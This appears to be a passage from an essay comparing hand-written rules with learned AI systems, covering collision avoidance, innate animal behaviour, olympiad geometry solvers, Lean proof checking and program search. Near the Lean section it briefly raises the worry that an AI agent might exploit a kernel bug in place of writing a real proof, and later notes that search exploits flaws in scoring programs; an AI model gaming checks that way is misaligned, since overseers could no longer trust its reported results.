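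Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written thresholds with a computed table. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote a model of how aircraft are likely to move in the next few seconds, and assigned a penalty to a collision and a much smaller one to each alert. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert. If an alert would cut the chance of collision from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 with an alert and 0.03 without one, so the system alerts. If it would cut the chance only from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.011 with an alert and 0.005 without one, so the system waits.

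The entries in this table come from search through a hand-written model, as the solution of checkers did, rather than from human authors or a program that learned by flying. The engineers did, however, tune the system on simulated encounters based on radar records. In simulations it is safer than TCAS and raises fewer unnecessary alarms. Most airliners still carry TCAS, mainly because new equipment takes time to certify and install, so TCAS's long service is poor evidence that its rules are better.

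The table for the drone version, ACAS Xu, took up more than two gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, which together took up a few megabytes. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked the networks with a method that covers every possible input in a given range, which no flight test can do. They proved that the networks obeyed several hand-written safety rules and found an input that made a network break another.

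## What animals and children can do before they learn

Nobody wrote the rules a spider follows to build a web, unlike the rules in MYCIN and TCAS. If the spider did not learn them either, learning during its own life is not necessary for that behaviour. Hidden practice is hard to rule out, so researchers control what a young animal experiences before they test it.

### Spiders, calves and chicks

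In *Experience and the orb web*, Reed, Witt and colleagues (1970) confined cross spiders in tubes for three weeks to 194 days, some from before they had built their first web. After release, the spiders built smaller webs than littermates raised in large frames. The confined spiders' glands were making silk more slowly, and this seems to explain the smaller webs better than lack of practice does. When the researchers repeatedly pulled thread from the glands before release, the webs were normal in size.

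The same spiders did need experience to use a web. Adults that had never caught prey on one ignored the flies in theirs.

Web-building is also flexible. Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021), in *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, got young spiders of another species to build webs in cylinders as narrow as 9 millimetres. Confined adults use fewer spokes, space the sticky spiral more closely and fix more spokes directly to the wall. The spiderlings made the same adjustments just as precisely, although the smallest weighed about 1/500 as much as an adult. A spider can hardly inherit a separate design for every gap, so it must inherit something more like a procedure for planning a web to fit the space it finds.

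Hoofed animals walk almost as soon as they are born. *Understanding Behavioural Development of Calves in Natural Settings to Inform Calf Management* reports that wild bison calves stand about 11 minutes after birth. The healthy lambs filmed for *Experimental Modelling of the Consequences of Brief Late Gestation Asphyxia* stood after about 20 minutes and were suckling after 41. Human babies take about a year to walk, which might suggest that calves are born able to walk and babies have to learn.

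Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009) found in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans* that the difference between species in when they start walking mostly disappears if we count from conception. Across 24 species, including humans, adult brain mass accounted for 94% of the variation in when walking starts. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that sheep and elk mothers carry their young for longer, and that the young don't mature faster than other mammals. So brain growth largely determines when babies and calves take their first steps. But this doesn't rule out a role for practice, because calves move their legs in the womb and toddlers fall often before they walk well.

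Domestic chicks allow a stricter test because researchers can hatch them in darkness and control everything they see. *When shapes are more than shapes* points out that nobody can do this to a human baby. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched 765 chicks this way and tested each once for six minutes on a runway with a screen at either end. The screens showed 13 moving points of light. In one film the points followed the joints of a walking hen. In others they turned together like a solid object, or wandered at random at the same average speed.

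The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the solid object or the random points. But they showed no preference for the hen over a walking cat, or over a scrambled hen in which each point moved correctly but was in the wrong place. They seem to hatch with a preference for anything that moves like an animal with a backbone. A chick then becomes attached to a particular moving object, usually its mother, through a rapid kind of learning called imprinting. The preference makes the chick likely to imprint on the right object.

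Even this inborn preference may need physical activity to bring it out. The researchers first put each chick on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour, because earlier work had shown that chicks need such activity for their preferences to develop. One-day-old chicks also choose a round shape when they hear "bouba" and a spiky one when they hear "kiki", as people do, according to Loconsole and Regolin (2026), in *Matching sounds to shapes*. However, *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports a failure to find another plausible preference.

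### The wasp that was supposed to be a machine

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of rigid inborn behaviour. The female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out and drags it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times. The behaviour resembles a program stuck in a loop, and Dennett used the story for thirty years.

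*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repeats in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species were no longer fooled after two or three attempts and dragged the cricket straight in. He decided that these wasps were the exceptions. The version that philosophers quote comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out his source's description of an American wasp that stopped repeating the routine.

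In the most recent test that Keijzer found, published in 1985, the biologist Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve inspected the burrow again every time, ten broke out of the loop, and the other nine gave up searching or stopped for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in badly. Another researcher noticed that some digger wasps go inside partly to turn round.

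So the story is exaggerated. Some wasps do repeat the same behaviour for as long as anyone watches, but others change it after a few failed attempts, which is learning.

### What a genome can hold

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, like the spider's web-building. He points out that animals have little time to learn. One network that answered questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To get as many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. Some AI researchers infer that children must have a far better way of learning without labels. Zador replies that it would be hard to explain, even with a very clever learning method, how a colt walks within hours or a spider hatches ready to hunt.

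He proposes instead that the genome specifies much of the brain's wiring. Related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Evolution should favour inborn abilities where possible. If one animal's young are born with 98% of their eventual ability, and a rival's are born with 50% and take a month to catch up, more of the first animal's young will survive the month. Learning is useful when the facts differ from one lifetime or place to the next. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to find out where the local ones are.

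The human genome is much too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each has four possible values, which take 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits. Zador puts the brain at 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10^14 connections in total. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the whole list would take at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair were used to describe the brain. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough for such a list, since the worm's 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections, which would take roughly 60,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

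The human genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring a brain. Zador's simplest example is a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, which can specify a grid of any size.

Learning may not have to supply everything the genome doesn't spell out, because a short description can specify many connections. One sentence, for example, can describe a regular grid of 10^14 connections. The genome's size limits how detailed inborn wiring can be, but a great deal of competence might fit within that limit.

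The length of the human genome supports Turing's case for a child machine. The whole genome is only six times as long as the program he thought could hold a conversation, and it has to describe the rest of the body as well as the brain. If we ignore whatever the egg cell contributes, a newborn's mind must have a fairly short description, though nobody knows how to write it.

### Putting a network through the bottleneck

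Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck", and his group has tested the idea on neural networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a small network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network to recognise handwritten digits and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. About 2,000 numbers in the small network could generate the large network's 600,000 weights.

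They then generated a new large network and tested it on digits before any training. It classified 94% correctly, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for a fully trained network. On colour photographs in ten categories, with 92-fold compression, accuracy was 76% before training and 89% after full training.

These networks started ahead but did not learn faster. Weights inherited from the digit task even slowed a network's learning when it had to recognise clothing. The most interesting benefit was in teaching a simulated cheetah to run. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as sliding on its back. The compressed version ran normally, and it adapted sooner when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger.

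Two newer studies had similar results. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) found that networks grown from a small artificial genome did much better than randomly wired ones, although the random group contained only 65 competent networks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports large compression with no loss of performance on two tasks.

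The experiments show that a short description can carry a skill, but not that anyone could write the description without data, because the small network in Shuvaev and colleagues' method copied weights already trained on the task. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that evolution works differently, since animals do not pass what they learn in life directly to their offspring's genes.

### Whether evolution counts as learning

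Still, the information in a real genome also came from the world. Animals with poorly adapted behaviour left fewer young, and the surviving genomes reflect this. Zador describes evolution as an outer optimisation loop around the inner loop of learning within a lifetime, and says that training a network has to achieve what both do. He suggests that supervised learning could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

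Someone who thinks learning is necessary could reply that the spider's lineage learned to build webs, even though the spider itself didn't. That explains the spider, but if a skill counts as learned whenever experience went into its making, then the rules of the expert system MYCIN were learned too, because they came from doctors' experience. The claim that learning is necessary would then be true of every competent system we know of, and we could no longer use it to distinguish an expert system from a language model.

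The claim is true only in a weaker form, that useful knowledge has to come from contact with the world at some point. This rules out building a competent machine by pure reason, as the no-free-lunch theorems already did, but it doesn't help a builder choose between writing rules and collecting data.

The narrower usage of "learning" is better for this question. On that usage, an individual can do something complicated without having learned it, so not every competent system must learn for itself. This does not show that web-building is intelligent. Dretske, for instance, would deny that the spider has its own reasons for what it does.

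The spider's inborn skill also doesn't show that people could write its rules. Zador estimates that evolution shaped animal genomes through countless quadrillions of lives over hundreds of millions of years. Brooks could write rules for a six-legged walking robot without such a search because he understood the problem. For harder skills, builders who lack that understanding need to search through experience instead, and training a network does this much faster than evolution.

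### What children know about grammar

Language is the most debated case of possible inborn knowledge in humans. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that children know things about grammar that they could not have worked out from what they hear. He called this the poverty of the stimulus.

English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" A child could explain this with the rule "move the first 'is' to the front" or "move the main clause's 'is' to the front". The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker says. Chomsky thought that many children never hear a question that would show which rule is right, yet they all end up using the main-clause rule. He concluded that children are born expecting grammar to depend on the structure of a sentence and not simply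 on the order of its words.

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had thirty children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but never the one the first-"is" rule predicts.

No learner can generalise without some inductive bias, so both sides should agree that children have one. They disagree about whether it is specific to language, and about how much of the evidence children need is missing from what they hear. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found the supposedly missing sentences in ordinary texts, including a newspaper. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that such sentences made up fewer than one in a thousand of the questions in recorded speech to a child. That might still be enough, since a child who hears 300,000 questions a year could hear a couple of hundred useful ones.

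Language models now form these questions correctly, and nobody wrote a grammar into them. This refutes the claim that no general learner could infer the rule from examples. But the models are trained on trillions of words, and a child who hears ten million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, made the comparison between language models and children fairer by limiting models to 100 million words, about what a child hears in ten years. The first winner picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 85% of the time, on a test where individual people agree with the official answers about 89% of the time. However, most of its training text was not speech to children.

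When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks only on transcripts of such speech, the networks predicted it well. But on questions like the one about the barking dog, they behaved more as if they had learned a rule based on word order. Children don't behave this way, which is good evidence that they bring something to learning that those networks lacked.

The children's advantage over the networks need not be an inborn grammar. A child can see the dog and wants an answer, while the networks had only a few million words of text. Training time may matter too. In another 2023 study, Shikhar Murty and colleagues trained standard networks on an artificial version of the task, and the networks switched to the structural rule if training continued long after they had mastered their examples.

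Chomsky and two co-authors raised a different objection in the *New York Times* in 2023. They argued that language models learn "impossible" languages as easily as possible ones, and so can't explain why human languages are the way they are. An impossible language uses rules that no human language does, such as putting the marker for a verb's tense exactly four words after the verb.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on altered versions of it. The models learned the altered versions less well, especially those with shuffled words. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the experiment compared the counting rule with ordinary English, where the marker stays next to the verb, rather than with a language that moves the marker according to sentence structure. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and alterations, and found that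 in most cases the model learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

On present evidence, Chomsky seems to be right that these models lack whatever restricts human languages. His opponents can answer that the restrictions may come from limits on human memory or the needs of conversation rather than from an inborn grammar. They can also say that being able to learn languages people can't doesn't make a machine worse at English.

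For building machines, that second answer is strong as long as text is plentiful. A four-year-old speaks well after hearing perhaps 40 million words. If children need a head start specific to language to do this, a builder who wants a machine to learn from so few words may have to supply one, either by writing it by hand or by running a search that does what evolution did.

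## Systems that combine learned and written parts

A system can also combine hand-written parts with parts that learn from data. Researchers can test how much each part contributes by removing or replacing it and running the system on the same problems. The most thorough tests of this kind are in geometry, where several groups have run their programs on the same 30 problems.

### Olympiad geometry

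*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that combines a hand-written deduction engine with a trained language model. The program works on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Each problem requires a proof about a diagram.

The engine has a list of rules, such as that two triangles with the same three side lengths have the same angles. It applies these rules to the facts of the problem, then to the new facts that result, until it reaches the goal or can find no new facts. It also solves equations relating angles, lengths and ratios.

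Many proofs need a point that isn't in the original diagram. In Trinh and colleagues' example, the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine gets stuck, so the language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then use BD = DC to show that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the model and the engine take turns until they find a proof or run out of time. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because only the engine makes deductions.

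The model learned to suggest points by training on the engine's deductions. The researchers generated almost a billion random starting diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could from each, and traced each fact back to the points its proof relied on. If a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with proofs that used extra points, without any human proofs. Hand-written rules generated all the training data, much as Stockfish's old evaluation helped train the networks that replaced it.

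The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems, and the engine and model together solved 25. The average IMO gold medallist would have solved 25.9. GPT-4, writing whole proofs without an engine, solved none. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* when they tested their improved model without its engine. Most of its individual steps were correct, but it could not write a complete proof.

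Each part seemed essential because removing it made the system worse, but something else might have done the same job.

One alternative is Wu's method, an algebraic technique that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It turns a diagram into equations between coordinates. To prove that the diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half, for instance, we can put its corners at (0, 0), (*a*, 0), (*a* + *b*, *c*) and (*b*, *c*). Both diagonals then have the same midpoint, ((*a* + *b*)/2, *c*/2). Wu's method does this sort of calculation systematically for much harder problems.

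Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 15 with it, 14 of them in less than five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 without any trained model. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve.

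Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further by replacing the trained model with hand-written rules of thumb for where to add points. Their program, HAGeo, calculates positions on an actual drawing to find coincidences, such as three lines crossing at a single point. That point is probably worth adding, because three lines rarely meet by accident. The program picks some of these candidates at random, reruns the engine, and tries again with a different selection, up to 4,096 times.

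| Engine | Source of extra points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's | None | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Hand-written templates | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's, plus Wu's method | None | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry's | Trained model | 25 |
| HAGeo's | None | 15 |
| HAGeo's | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo's | Hand-written heuristics | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2's | Trained models | 30 |

Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was invalid because it assumed without proof that three points lay on a line, so they credited AlphaGeometry with 24 proofs.

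The trained model added 11 problems to the engine's score, but random points added 10 to the score of a similar engine. Most of the benefit on these problems therefore came from having extra points and trying many of them, rather than from what the model had learned.

The comparison favours HAGeo in one way, because its engine runs about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and can test far more suggestions in the same time. When Duan and colleagues compared the programs on 409 problems that were harder on average, AlphaGeometry solved 177, the random-point program 204 and HAGeo 263. AlphaGeometry was using its slower engine and a narrower search than in its original test. Nobody knows how its model would have done with HAGeo's engine.

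AlphaGeometry2 comes closest to an answer because it combines trained models with a fast engine. On a wider set of 50 IMO problems, the engine solved 16 alone and 42 with the models, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist. But Chervonyi and colleagues didn't test the new engine with random points, so we can't tell how many of the extra 26 problems needed a trained model.

*Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (2026) describes a hybrid that combines fewer than 200 written rules with a Claude model that had no special training in geometry. It solved 21 of the 30 problems. Removing the steps that the model proposed cut the hybrid's average accuracy on other tests by 19.3 percentage points, about twice as much as removing any other part.

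Some systems have dropped the engine. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad by writing proofs entirely in ordinary language. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that an AI earned a perfect score for the first time a year later. The engine had looked indispensable when GPT-4 scored zero because it was making up for a weak model.

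### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Somebody has to read a proof in ordinary language to check it, which is manageable for six olympiad problems but not for a proof of millions of lines.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Its core is a small program called the kernel, which tests each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The test is the same whether the step came from a professor, a search program or a language model.

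To prove in Lean that the square of every odd number is odd, for example, we can write the odd number as 2*k* + 1. We then have to supply a whole number *m* for which (2*k* + 1)² = 2*m* + 1. Since (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, *m* must be 2*k*² + 2*k*. If a language model suggests 2*k*² + *k* instead, the two sides don't match and the proof fails. Checking a suggested *m* takes only algebra, even though finding the right one may take insight or luck.

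On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years.

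Lean's users certified it in a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
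4. The proof is valid. The official kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

The statement needs its own check because a kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem means what its author says it means. For example, a kernel would accept a valid proof about a badly defined "prime number". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out these four criteria eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, and warned that AI-written Lean code needs such tests before anyone relies on it.

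The fourth check uses several programs because kernels can have bugs too. AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's kernel, whose developers had to deal with some in August 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains the hope that a bug in one checker won't be in the others. Some people also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had never seen an agent do this without being told to try.

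de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote one of these extra checkers, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that the checker can accept only consistent mathematics. The official kernel then checked that proof. Con-leche therefore helped to certify a theorem that Claude had also helped to prove. Relying on con-leche alone would be circular, but the official kernel and the other independent checkers reached the same verdict.

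Claude, a learned system, produced the steps of the Riemann proof, and written rules guarantee that they are correct. People chose the rules of logic and the definitions, and Claude's training does not affect whether a step obeys them.

Lean's rules could in principle have produced the steps as well. A short hand-written program could generate every possible text in order of length, pass each to the kernel, and stop at the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Since a proof exists, the program would eventually find one. But with 100 possible characters, there are 10^2,000 texts of only 1,000 characters, and the shortest Lean proof posted so far has about 76,000 lines. Learning was useful because it narrowed the search to a few steps worth trying.

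Rubinstein is still working, with the help of AI models, on an account that mathematicians can follow. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. So mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true while still working out why.

### Learned systems that write rules

A learned system can also write the rules that another program follows. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes FunSearch, in which a language model proposes short programs and an ordinary computer tests them.

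Packing boxes is a simple example. Items arrive one at a time, and the aim is to use as few boxes as possible. A common hand-written rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest box that still has room for it. Suppose each box holds 10 kilograms and items weighing 6, 5, 2, 4 and 3 kilograms arrive in that order. Best fit puts the 6 in one box and the 5 in another, adds the 2 to the first and the 4 to the second, and needs a third box for the 3.

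People write the program that packs the items and counts the boxes. FunSearch changes only the function that chooses a box for each item. One cycle, with an invented improvement, would go like this:

1. **Proposing.** FunSearch puts functions that have scored well, such as best fit, into a prompt and asks the model for a better one. The model suggests using a box that the item would fill exactly, if there is one, and otherwise the emptiest open box with room.
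2. **Running.** The computer packs the items with the new function. It would throw the function away if it crashed or took too long.
3. **Scoring.** The 6 and the 5 go into separate boxes as before, but the 2 now joins the 5. The 4 then fills the first box and the 3 fills the second, so the score is two boxes instead of three.
4. **Keeping.** FunSearch stores the function with its score, and later prompts are more likely to include functions with high scores.

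A full run repeats this about a million times. The functions FunSearch actually found use a similar idea, choosing the fullest box only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On one set of tests with 5,000 items, best fit exceeded the theoretical minimum number of boxes by 4.0%, and FunSearch's function exceeded it by 0.7%. FunSearch also improved on a record in pure mathematics by finding 512 points with no three in a line in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. The best set known before had 496.

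AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, applies the same cycle to whole programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and this saved about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The rule gives each machine the score

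−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would take half of the free processors and half of the free memory on one machine. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On another machine it would take half of the processors but only an eighth of the memory, and the score is −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4) = −4.875. The first machine wins, because the job leaves it with a balanced supply of both. Google preferred this rule to a trained network partly because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and fix it.

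The language model contributes good guesses to such a search. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a different task, explaining the mistakes that people make on ARC puzzles. The researchers started with a correct program for each puzzle and looked for small edits that would make it give the same wrong answer as a person. A hand-written search tried all 16 million possible changes to a single line and accounted for 25.8% of the mistakes. A language model proposed edits, which the researchers then ran and checked, and these accounted for 52.5%. Some of this gap arose because the model could change several lines at once, which allows far too many combinations to search exhaustively. But with only 15 proposals per mistake, the model also found 89% of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

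### Heuristics for planning

In planning, learned methods can be compared with rules that experts have refined for decades. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as delivering a set of parcels. It relies on a heuristic, which estimates how far each situation is from the goal. Researchers have written heuristics that work on any planning problem. A popular one solves an easier version of the task, in which actions never undo anything, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate.

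*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested heuristics that language models wrote in Python, each for one kind of problem. For deliveries, a heuristic might count two actions for each parcel waiting for collection and one for each parcel already on the van, so three waiting parcels and two loaded ones would give an estimate of eight actions. The researchers collected several heuristics for each kind of problem and kept the one that did best on practice tasks. These heuristics solved many more new tasks than the best general ones, although they ran in slow Python code and the general ones in highly optimised C++.

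This is a success, but the two kinds of heuristic were written for different jobs. A general heuristic has to work on problems its author never heard of, while the model was given a description of each kind of problem and some practice tasks. A person who wrote a heuristic specifically for parcels would probably beat the general ones too. The model's advantage is that it writes a special heuristic for every kind of problem at almost no cost, while nobody would pay experts to do the same.

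The hand-written planner also allows only legal actions, so any plan it returns will work, and a poor heuristic only makes the search slower. Language models that write plans directly can return plans that fail, although they have improved quickly. In a later study by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA, one of the strongest hand-written planners. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, whereas LAMA doesn't use the meaning of names.

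### Whether such programs count as hand-written

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a learned rule in symbolic form, like one of ID3's decision trees, because a trained model proposed it and it scored well on simulated jobs. It looks like something an engineer would write, and it runs without a neural network.

It isn't always clear whether a rule was learned or written by people. If FunSearch's model had returned best fit, it would have been repeating a rule from its training data that people invented. An engineer might also read a learned rule, understand why it works and write a different one based on the same idea. The new rule would be hand-written, but the engineer would have learned from a machine, as the teams that wrote rules for cheque processing learned from records.

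For someone who has to maintain the program, a rule's form probably matters more than whether it was learned or written by hand. Companies that bought rule-based software in 2013 wanted rules they could inspect and change, and a learned rule in a few lines of code gives them that. Learning the rule also avoids the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, since no expert has to explain anything.

People have to write the scoring program instead. This is easy for packing boxes but very hard for judging whether a joke is funny. Mistakes in the program are also harmful, because the search will find functions that exploit them. If the box-packing program counted boxes but did not check their weight, the best-scoring function would put everything in one box.

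### Written principles and trained behaviour

Some rules that people write for AI systems are not checked by a scoring program or kernel. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes in plain English how the company's models should behave. It affects their behaviour largely through training, whereas an expert system like MYCIN carries out each written rule directly.

*Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes one way to combine written rules with learning. Researchers gave a model the text of a safety policy and had it reason about how the policy applied to various requests. Another model, which also had the text, scored the answers. The researchers then trained the first model on good answers without showing it the policy, so that it would learn to recall and apply the policy unprompted. People wrote the policy, but the model's behaviour depends on weights set by training.

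*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept some firm limits but dropped much of its detailed advice on style. Its reason is that instructions can't cover every situation, and a more capable model has to use judgment in the rest. OpenAI is also looking into training methods that would teach models why the principles matter.

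Suppose someone asks an AI agent to free up space on a computer, and the largest folder holds the only copy of their wedding photographs. A rule about photographs would help, but the next case might involve a half-finished novel or a tax record. Waltz's argument about rare cases applies to instructions as much as to diagnoses, because each extra rule covers fewer cases than the one before. An agent that understands what the person wanted will ask before deleting any of these files.

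MYCIN's builders could not have used a principle like "care", because their program had no general knowledge to interpret it with. OpenAI can use one because its models have learned what the word means from human writing. So better learning has let people write fewer, more general rules.

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, sees this as part of a wider change, in which symbols are becoming less important for machines' own reasoning and more important for telling machines what people want. For example, self-driving cars that track one another well enough don't need traffic lights at a crossing only they use, but a pedestrian still does. Sun's view fits the Model Spec, and also the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had to get right before a machine's proof could mean anything to them. It fits Lean's kernel and AlphaEvolve's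 scheduling rule less well, since the computation there is still symbolic.

Principles that work through training are also much harder to enforce than rules that a program carries out. Lean's kernel, for example, checks every step of every proof. Researchers have proved that small collision-avoidance networks obey certain safety rules, but those rules were about distances and speeds, and nobody has defined care as exactly. OpenAI can only test its models on a sample of situations and retrain them when they behave badly, and the sample is most likely to miss the unusual situations that call for judgment.
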